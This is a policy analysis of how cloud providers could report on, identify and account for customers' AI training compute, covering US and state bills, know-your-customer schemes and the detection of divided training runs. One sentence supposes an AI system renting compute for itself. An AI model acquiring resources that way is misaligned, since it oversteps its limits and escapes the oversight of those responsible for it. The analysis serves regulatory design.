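Executive Order 14110 came closest to requiring reports from both developers and cloud providers. Developers had to tell the government about covered training runs and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model, but Commerce had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order. Even in full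 operation, the order would not have made providers report on American customers. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and check domestic customers' use above the threshold.

California's SB 1047 would have required more of providers. Whenever a customer bought enough compute to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. These duties correspond to record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Operators would have had to show their records to the state's attorney general on request, but not to report routinely on customers. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost but did not single out the duties on cluster operators.

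The laws now in force rely on developers. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must document the compute it used and notify the European Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold. The Act calls such a developer a "provider", which readers may mistake for a cloud company. SB 53, California's replacement for SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

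New York's RAISE Act adds a registry, in which large developers file a statement about themselves with an office in the state's financial regulator. The registry doesn't measure compute, but it gives the regulator a list of developers to compare with cloud providers' customer lists, if it had them.

The US has one current measure that regulates the supply of compute, the remote access rule, but it does not cover an American developer training a model in Indiana.

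### The bills of late 2026

The newest federal bills are much stricter with developers than the state laws are. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

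Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

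The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. The outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes duties for frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.

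The draft bill would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to count, but a limit on it would be hard to enforce without a measurement that the developer doesn't control. A cloud provider's records are the obvious candidate. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time to add a duty on providers.

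The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised it for tying coverage to large research and development investments, which spares smaller companies. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defined catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Under that definition, the developer is responsible even for a risk from storing the model, although a cloud company may own the disks.

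The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version relied on a market of private assessors that would take years to set up, while its ban on state laws would apply immediately. Trahan's revised bill drops the ban on stronger state laws, but it still depends on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

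A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of these. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which must include training, but the summary doesn't specify where the agency would get its information. The penalties would apply to any person or entity that tries to get around the pause. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted a forbidden training run might be covered, but it would have no duty to look for such runs.

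California's SB 27 depends on compute measurements more than any of the federal bills. Starting in April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that very large developers can use for frontier research and development. Those developers would publish "frontier visibility reports" that include how they divided their compute. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and that the regulator would have no power to audit them before then.

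SB 27 also lets each developer choose how to count operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could pick the counting method and chip assignments that produce the lowest research share. A company with several kinds of chip has more room to do this than a company with one. Records from cloud providers would establish the total and the number of chips of each kind, leaving the developer fewer figures to choose from, but they wouldn't show which jobs were research.

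None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which gave the Sanders bill "long odds" even before the election.

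States may act sooner, though Congress could stop them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it as written, it would probably override SB 27.

### Developers that own their data centres

Comparing a developer's report with its cloud provider's works only if the two are separate organisations, so this check can't cover most of the work of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. By Epoch AI's central estimates, these three together used slightly more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

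Heim and colleagues propose that the provider's duties also cover companies that supply compute to themselves. This would ensure that records exist when an investigator asks for them. But the same executives answer for the data-centre division's report and the model division's. A company that had decided to hide a run would make sure the reports agreed, although comparing them would let the regulator catch honest mistakes.

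Outside evidence, such as an electricity bill or a satellite photograph, can confirm that a large site exists and is busy, but not how many covered runs it completed. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, Meta's Prometheus site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than four days and almost a hundred such runs in a year. If a report listed two covered runs when there were really three, outside evidence would not reveal the omission at a site that large.

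Sales records have a similar limit. They can help the regulator find unregistered clusters by showing how many chips a developer bought, but they come from chip makers, which want to keep their customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that he had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that faces allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on the claim at a hearing in December 2026 and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress.

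When a developer trains on its own computers, someone independent has to inspect the company. The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would send independent verification organisations. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, without a new law.

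These people would mainly test models and review safety, but they could also read the logs of the cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. A list of the largest jobs over the past quarter, with the chips and hours each used, would give the regulator roughly the same information that a cloud provider reports for rented compute. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer is less independent than a government evaluator, and neither can be sure that the logs are complete. The total chip-hours in the logs should at least be consistent with the number of chips on the site, which the auditor can check against purchase records.

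A regulator should also require owners to register large clusters, as Executive Order 14110 did. Because this duty is tied to the machines, it applies whether or not the owner has customers, and it continues to apply when the cluster's use changes, as happened at xAI's Colossus 1.

### Providers that invest in or compete with their customers

A report from an outside provider is not necessarily independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic and compete with it, and SpaceXAI, another competitor, rents it a data centre.

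These ties can distort a provider's reports in opposite directions. A provider that has invested in a customer may go easy on it, because a penalty or a pause would reduce the value of the provider's stake and probably the customer's spending on compute. A provider that competes with a customer may be too strict, or may cite safety to slow the customer's work. It could also use a legal duty to collect information as an excuse to learn how many chips the customer needs for its next model and when training will start.

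Heim and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships had drawn the attention of competition authorities in the US and the UK. They expect oversight duties to have only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply to few providers and to customers running jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is reassuring about the wider cloud market but much less so about frontier AI, where those few providers and customers are the competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission ended its inquiry in January 2025 with a report in which staff raised concerns that included cloud partners' access to developers' sensitive technical and business information.

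The safest remedy is to give the provider little discretion. If the law specifies a form listing the customer, the chips and the hours, a provider can't soften a report on a company it has invested in, or exaggerate one on a competitor, without falsifying its own billing records. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reporting across providers to stop developers from evading the rules by splitting their work, but standard forms would also limit providers' discretion. Customers could also receive a copy of each report, so they could correct errors and see what a competitor had told the government.

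Verification leaves more room for judgement, so it needs more protection from conflicts of interest. Banks that advise one client while trading against another keep the two groups of staff apart, and a cloud provider could similarly separate its compliance staff from its model developers. The regulator could also send independent inspectors to check customers in which a provider has a large stake. These inspections would be expensive because they would cover most of the biggest customers, but there are only a few such customers.

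A conflict of interest can do the most damage in enforcement. If a regulator let SpaceXAI decide by itself to cut off Anthropic for a suspected violation, SpaceXAI could use that power to harm a competitor. Heim and colleagues already advise keeping verification and enforcement separate, since a violation may call for a response other than a cut-off. For customers that compete with their provider, the regulator could go further and reserve the cut-off decision for itself. The provider could still suspend access briefly in an emergency, and the regulator would review the suspension within days.

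### Objections to acting as the regulator's agent

Cloud companies promise confidentiality, and they worry that customers will not trust a provider that reports on them. Heim and colleagues concede that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They mainly reply that the duties can be narrow. A hospital or shop with an ordinary cloud account would never come near the reporting threshold, and providers already hold the information the regulator needs about the few customers above it. This reply is less convincing for a large foreign AI developer, which would appear in the reports and could move to a country that does not require them.

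Companies also object to the cost and the risk of blame. If a provider faces a penalty for missing a training run but none for a false alarm, it will report every large customer. American banks are in this position with suspicious transactions, and they file millions of reports a year. Regulators should therefore require cloud providers to report facts rather than suspicions. Congress could also protect providers from customer lawsuits over reports they file in good faith, as it does for banks.

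Heim and colleagues answer the general complaint that private companies shouldn't do a regulator's work by pointing out that many already do. Banks verify their customers' identities and act to stop illicit payments. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. The comparison with banks is imperfect, since a bank can see each payment while a cloud provider normally can't see what its customer is computing. Airlines are closer to what a cloud provider could manage, because they check whether passengers meet conditions the government has set and don't have to work out who is dangerous. A cloud provider would be doing the same kind of work if it asked for a notification receipt before supplying a large cluster.

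In the US the objection is also a legal one, because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, can apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker first. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to search for it.

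On these precedents, courts are probably more likely to uphold a duty to report billing records than a duty to examine customers' work for signs of a violation. That is another reason to begin with record keeping and short factual reports, and to let providers challenge any demand for more.

A duty meant for a dozen AI developers could also gradually spread to ordinary customers. Heim and colleagues accept that governments could misuse reporting powers or extend them too far. A legislature could reduce the danger by writing the providers' cut-off into the statute and letting the regulator raise it but not lower it. But the regulator would then have to go back to the legislature if better algorithms made smaller training runs worth watching.

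## Identifying the customer behind an account

A provider's report on a large customer is of little use if the customer is a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and hides the people behind it. Banks have long faced this problem, and the law requires them to establish who their customers are and who owns them, a practice called "know your customer", or KYC.

Two proposals would bring similar checks to cloud computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out detailed checks for the few customers that use very large amounts of compute. The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required lighter checks on every foreign customer of an American cloud provider. Both proposals were stricter than ordinary practice. Companies had told the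 department that there was no standard set of details they collected before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment.

### From company documents to resellers

The provider first collects documents that identify the customer. Egan and Heim list the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, senior managers and tax number. The Commerce proposal required less information about the company and more about the account, including the source of payment, telephone number and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. It left out national identification numbers, which the department thought too burdensome to verify. The provider then checks the details against an independent source, such as a government's company register. This confirms that the company exists and who runs it on paper, but almost anyone can register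 a company. The requirement also makes it harder for an AI system to rent compute for itself, since a real legal entity would have to be behind the account.

Next the provider looks for the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the customer. Both proposals borrow their definition from American financial regulation: an individual who either exercises "substantial control" over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The 25% test alone is easy to get around. Suppose one person owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the customer. Multiplying the two shares gives 24%, just under the limit, yet that person controls the holding company and therefore 40% of the customer's votes. The substantial-control test is meant for such cases, but the Department of Commerce was still asking the public what the phrase should mean. Someone may also control the customer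 without owning any shares, for instance by holding a loan that it can't repay. Where a rule concerns companies rather than individuals, as the remote access rule does, the provider must also find out where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

Once the provider has the names, it can screen them against government lists. The main American ones are the list of people and firms under financial sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Screening is cheap, and a true match is strong evidence. However, a new company won't be on any list, so screening works only if the provider has already correctly identified the owner.

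The provider also asks what the customer wants the compute for. Egan and Heim would accept a general description, plus details of anyone the customer will sublet the machines to. The Commerce proposal went further for foreign training runs and required an estimate of the number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator, how the developer protects its weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. The provider knows the type of accelerator and the rental dates from its own contract. Allison and Triolo (2024) point out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that it would have to take the customer's word for most of the rest.

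A customer's owners and plans can change during a long contract. The Department of Commerce's proposal would have required customers to tell the provider about new beneficial owners. Providers would have had to recheck their information periodically and certify every year that they had kept their procedures up to date. A customer that hid its owner at the start is unlikely to report a new one, so the provider also needs its own sources, such as company registers and news of takeovers. The proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used. That seems short for AI, because a model can stay in use longer, and California's SB 1047 would have required seven years.

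Customers are hardest to identify when they rent through a reseller, which rents capacity from a provider and rents it on to others. The provider may have no record of who uses the machines. The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, involve a similar separation between the buyer of the chips and their users. Under the Commerce proposal, an American reseller would have had the same duties as a provider. A foreign reseller would have needed its own identification programme, and the provider would have had to stop dealing with it within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed a compliance failure. The provider would have had to give the department a copy of the reseller's written procedures on request, but these would not have identified the reseller's customers.

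For very large orders, it would be better to require the reseller to give the provider the final customer's name and ownership file before the provider supplies the chips. Resellers will object that the provider could use the file to take the customer from them, so they could send it to the regulator instead. The provider would then need only confirmation that the regulator had received it.

### What should prompt a closer look

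Egan and Heim propose that the government define "high-risk" profiles and that providers report every customer that fits one. Their suggested warning signs include a match on a sanctions or export-control list, an unclear source of money, and a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day need. Another is strong links to a "country of concern", such as owners who live there, a director currently affiliated with a research institution there, logins from there, or large data transfers in either direction.

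These signs differ greatly in value. A confirmed match on a list is reason enough to stop an order. Unexplained money is nearly as useful, because a large cluster costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is hard to invent a plausible source for that much money. An unusually large request is a clear sign but a rare one, because a developer can do a great deal with a cluster far smaller than the largest.

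Links to a country are much weaker evidence. Many honest AI companies have foreign investors, directors with university posts abroad and staff who log in while travelling. If providers had to report every such link, they would report a large share of the industry, and the burden would fall mostly on people from a few countries. A provider that finds such a link should ask the customer about it, and report it only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

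A company's age is also an unreliable signal. A new firm with a huge order looks suspicious, but Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded in June 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised $1 billion within about three months. It is useful to ask who invested, because a genuine start-up can answer quickly.

### Egan and Heim's limit on the burden

Egan and Heim would apply the full checks only to customers above a threshold of total compute. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. That training run cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer near the threshold could afford to comply. Only a handful of models would have exceeded the threshold in 2023, and the few providers able to supply that much compute were among the largest technology companies.

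The provider would track each customer's total from its billing records, set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and complete the checks before the customer reached it. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. They thought most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, because frontier training costs so much more than other AI work. Growth in the industry has weakened that forecast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4. The scheme allows for such growth by having the government review the threshold regularly. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would again limit it to a small number of customers, probably about ten firms in 2026.

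A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows a customer's total compute until the customer has used it. Egan and Heim acknowledge this, but note that developers have to reserve thousands of scarce chips in advance and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. The provider can therefore check the customer before training starts. The size of the order is a better trigger for these checks than the running total, which can serve as a backstop for customers that grow in small steps. The cut-off that suits providers, 5,000 H100 equivalents, would work for customers too.

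Egan and Heim also thought there could be two tiers, with light checks on all cloud customers and full checks on the largest. They hoped to add the full checks to a rule the US government had already promised.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

That rule began as a measure against hackers. News emerged in 2020 that intruders linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. President Trump responded in January 2021 with an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Allison and Triolo write that work on the rule stalled early in the Biden administration because industry objected. The work later resumed, and Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign training runs.

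The rule proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, including those on free trials, but to report only those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce left the technical definition of such a model, which might include a compute threshold, to later notices.

A provider would have had 15 days to report a covered transaction. The duty would have applied to any deal that "could result" in the training of a covered model, which describes almost any large rental to a foreign AI company. Awareness of a high probability of such training would have been enough to trigger the duty, so a provider couldn't have protected itself by asking no questions. In one of the department's examples, an American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and provides part of the investment as cloud credits. The company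 would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model.

The proposal largely exempted American customers. Providers would have collected customers' details to find out whether they were American, but would not have had to verify Americans further unless a foreign owner was involved or the customer resold its account abroad. Americans were treated differently because the executive orders dealt with foreign threats. The exemption would also have given a foreign developer a reason to set up an American company to conceal its identity.

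A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification duties by running an approved programme against abuse of its services. The department would have considered, among other things, whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared its threat analysis with other companies. Exempt providers would still have had to file the reports on training runs. That was sensible, because a programme designed to catch hackers would not necessarily detect an ordinary paying customer who was training a model.

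#### What it would have cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would affect. For the low estimate, it counted 25 cloud providers, some of which already do what the rule would require. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them don't resell cloud services.

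The department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes, or $39 of a manager's time. It assumed that each firm would check only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks far too low for the biggest providers. A provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million on the checks alone, unless it automated them.

Reports on training runs and foreign resellers account for only about 9% of the total at either end of the range. In the high estimate, identifying customers and updating the identification programmes account for 84%. A regime that checked only very large orders would avoid most of that 84%.

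#### What the public comments said

The department had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, before it added the part about AI. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but many wanted each provider to be free to adapt them to its own risks. Some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. Others expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers. A few opposed any exemptions.

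The i2Coalition, an association of internet infrastructure companies, joined other trade associations in asking Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to reconsider the full proposal. BSA, which represents software companies, asked for changes to the identification programme and for narrower reporting on foreign customers, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

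According to Allison and Triolo, the American plans also worried French AI experts, who warned in a report to President Macron that the plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' development of AI. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, while cloud companies confirmed only that the developers had done so. This is close to a notification receipt, and it would keep the details of a French training run out of American hands.

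A regime limited to a few hundred large orders would answer much of the industry's complaint, but not the French one.

#### What became of it

Commerce had hoped to issue a final rule by the end of 2024, but it appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The last event listed by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, is the end of the comment period on 29 April 2024. The requirement to report training runs lost its main legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The requirement to identify customers rests on the order he signed in 2021, so Commerce could in principle still finalize that part of the proposal.

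Export controls have given data-centre operators a different reason to learn who their customers are. After the remote access rule came out in November 2026, Morrison Foerster advised operators to review their customer checks promptly. But a company that does this to avoid an export violation has no duty to tell the government about its other customers.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

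Experience with banks suggests that a duty to identify and report customers achieves little until someone enforces it. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led to more evasion by customers, some of whom split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

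Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rules and receives the banks' reports. On these figures, compliance spending in the US is nearly 180 times FinCEN's budget, although police and bank supervisors bear public costs too.

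The benefits of this spending are much harder to establish. Egan and Heim give no figures for the share of banks' reports that investigators use or the share of criminal money that banks intercept. Nobody can measure the share intercepted directly, because the money that banks miss goes uncounted. The banking record is therefore weak evidence that identifying customers stops determined criminals, though it does support the claim that companies can identify customers on a large scale.

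A compute regime would have some advantages that banks lack, starting with far fewer customers to check. If 200 customers a year placed large orders and each check took 100 hours at the Commerce Department's rate of $118 an hour, the total would be about $2.4 million, which is very little compared with the value of the contracts. Large contracts also take time to negotiate, so a careful check need not delay them for long. Because the service lasts for months, a provider that discovers a false identity halfway through a training run can cut off the rest of the compute, whereas a bank can rarely recall a completed transfer. The developer may still keep a partly trained model if it has already copied the weights elsewhere.

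Shell companies are as much of a problem for cloud providers as for banks. To address them, FinCEN began requiring companies registered in the US to name the people who control them in a register from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so the register no longer helps identify who controls an American shell. Cloud providers that sell through resellers depend on the resellers' checks, much as a bank that handles payments for another bank's customers depends on that bank's checks.

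Cloud providers would be as tempted as banks to report too much, but the number of reports would matter less, because a small office could read every file even if providers reported all 200 large customers. The greater danger is that a "high-risk" label would come to mean very little, and the regulator would overlook the one customer who deserved it. It would be safer for providers to send the same ownership file for every large order and let the regulator judge the risk.

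### A new firm orders 20,000 accelerators

A hypothetical case shows how the checks work together. An American company founded four months ago wants to rent 20,000 H100s for six months. It orders them through an established American reseller, which rents them from a large cloud provider. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the order would cost about $175 million. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 146 days.

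The company's American founder owns 40%, and three investment funds own 20% each. The reseller does not know that a foreign AI developer on the Entity List controls two of the funds, supplies most of the money and intends to train its own model on the chips.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own records | An established reseller has rented 20,000 more chips | The new company's existence |
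| Company documents | The company is real, American and four months old | Who gives it instructions |
| Owners of 25% or more | The founder | The developer, whose two 20% stakes look unrelated |
| Screening against lists | No matches | The developer's entry, because its name is not in the file |
| Source of money | Two little-known funds are paying for most of the order | The developer, if the money passes through enough intermediaries |
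| Intended use | A claim to be training a model for business customers | Whose model it is |
| Logins | Connections from the developer's country | The same connections, if they pass through an American server |

The 2024 proposal would have required the reseller to carry out the identity checks. If the reseller had accepted the ownership file as it stood, it would have found an American company with one American owner above 25%, and its only remaining duty would have been "reasonable due diligence" on the claim to be American. If that had led it to the developer, it would have had to verify the foreign owner and, if the model met the technical definition, report the training run within 15 days.

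Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't depend on the customer's nationality, and an unclear source of money is one of its warning signs. But if the provider waited for the running total to approach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the 50% warning would come on day 73 and the 80% warning on day 117, when most of the training would be over. The warning sign for unusually large requests would probably not help, because 20,000 chips is a small order compared with the largest clusters of 2026.

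In this case, the company's funding is the best lead. The reseller should hold the order and ask each fund who controls it and where its capital comes from. If two of the funds name the same owner, their stakes add up to 40%, well over the limit, and screening that owner's name produces a match. If the funds refuse to answer, the company doesn't get the chips. These checks might delay an honest start-up with the same ownership structure by a few days.

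A more careful developer would avoid owning any part of the company. It could wait until a genuine start-up with genuine investors had passed every check and received its chips, then pay the start-up to run the training. The ownership file would be accurate and contain no sign of the arrangement. The scheme would be detected only if the reseller noticed a change in who was logging in or what the chips were doing, or if an employee reported it, which is why Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers.

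## Measuring compute use and adding up divided training runs

Once a provider knows who its customer is, it can roughly estimate how much compute the customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The estimate covers only what the customer rented from that provider.

### From rental records to an estimate

The simplest way to estimate compute use is to apply the compute formula to the chip type, number of chips and hours in the billing records, assuming a utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues call the result theoretical compute. A provider can calculate it for every customer without installing anything.

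An empirical estimate uses measurements instead of the assumed utilisation. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it has executed, though the provider may need the chip maker's software to read them. A provider that can't read the counters can measure power draw or how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but the draw doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, so it is only a rough guide and the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip.

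Network records help connect compute to particular jobs. If two groups of machines have no way to communicate, they are probably not working on the same job. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

Both kinds of estimate give only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that trains a model in stages at several providers can have a low total at each, but its rate will still be high.

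### Where the error comes from

In the compute formula, "utilisation" means the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, but many monitoring tools use the word for the share of time that a chip is busy. Confusing the two can make an estimate badly wrong. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet on Nvidia B200 chips that were computing about 94.5% of the time. The batch sizes and timings in the paper imply that each chip performed about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly a quarter of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. A provider that put 94.5% into the formula would overstate the run's compute about fourfold.

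Customers also pay for time when chips are broken or waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates clusters in which each chip fails about once a year, so that in a cluster of 150,000 chips, one fails every three and a half minutes. A job that stopped at every failure did useful work for 72% of the rented time. The share rose to 88% for a job that could continue on the remaining chips, and to 98% for one divided among eight independent groups of chips. The rented chip-hours are the same in all three cases, so idle time alone can change the amount of useful computation by about a third.

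The number format a customer uses can double the compute estimate, but rental records don't show the format. Some chip counters distinguish between formats. Without such counters, the provider has to ask the customer or assume the faster format.

Mixed jobs cause the largest errors, because the provider may know the total compute but not how much of it each model used. Counting OpenAI's 2025 inference compute as training would have roughly doubled its training total, and dividing that total among models could add further error.

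### One customer and three providers

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 30 days from each of three providers, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Utilisation | Compute at each provider (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 100% (upper limit) | 1.04 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

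At 40% utilisation, each provider correctly concludes that the compute it supplied is well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the total is above it. The total crosses the threshold at about 32% utilisation, which is an ordinary value, so rental records alone can't show whether the customer has crossed it. Adding the three records together doesn't reduce this uncertainty much. If the clusters are working on the same job, their utilisation will be similar, so the errors will be in the same direction and won't cancel out.

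A regulator can allow for the error by asking questions before the estimate reaches the legal threshold. If the regulator assumes 50% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on these chips, and the customer in the example has used 86 million. Setting the limit in chip-hours also means providers don't have to estimate utilisation. To allow for 8-bit training as well, the regulator would halve the limit to 28 million.

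A margin of this kind does little to help a provider that sees only a third of a customer's training run. To catch the customer on its own, each provider would have to report at a third of the threshold, or at a tenth if the customer might be using ten providers. The reports would then cover many customers far below the threshold, so it is better for someone to add up the providers' records.

If providers report every cluster above about 5,000 H100 equivalents, all three records in the example will reach the regulator anyway. The regulator then has to match them to one customer and find out whether the clusters were training the same model, because three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would produce the same total.

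Pooled totals are least informative about the biggest developers. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days at the speed and utilisation in the example, so its total would always be over the threshold. The totals are more useful for monitoring customers near the threshold and for finding customers who weren't known to be working at that scale.

### How Seferis and Fist would detect structuring

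Structuring, a term borrowed from banking, means dividing one training run into parts that each stay below a compute threshold. The most detailed plan for detecting it is in Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). They argue for each step but did not test the procedure on real or simulated cloud records, so nobody yet knows how many divided runs it would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag.

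They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record the main measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers can identify their customers.
- Providers can report large jobs, and who is behind them, to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

More than ten companies may now own a large enough cluster, but Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers isn't important. The assumption about customer identity matters much more, because the procedure adds up jobs separately for each customer. If three companies with the same hidden owner each rented a cluster, the procedure would count them as three smaller customers.

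The procedure has a time limit because Seferis and Fist don't expect to make a hidden run impossible. They would be satisfied if it took three years or more, because by then the frontier would have moved on. That is a reasonable goal for a regime meant to cover only the most advanced models, but not for one meant to limit access to a fixed level of capability.

They divide structuring into three categories. A developer can train a model as a sequence of separate jobs. It can train copies of the model on several clusters at once and combine the results. It can also disguise the training as another kind of work.

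#### The procedure

The provider first compares three measurements of each job with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. It classes a job as training if all three exceed their limits or if the customer has declared it as training. If only one or two exceed their limits, the job is "potentially training". The provider clears a job only if all three are below their limits. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24 per job, so that the provider doesn't overlook the parts of a divided run.

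Whoever holds the pooled records then examines every period between the start of a customer's earliest uncleared job and the end of the latest. They add up the compute used by jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If a total reaches the legal threshold, or the rate of computing reaches a separate limit, the customer is due for inspection.

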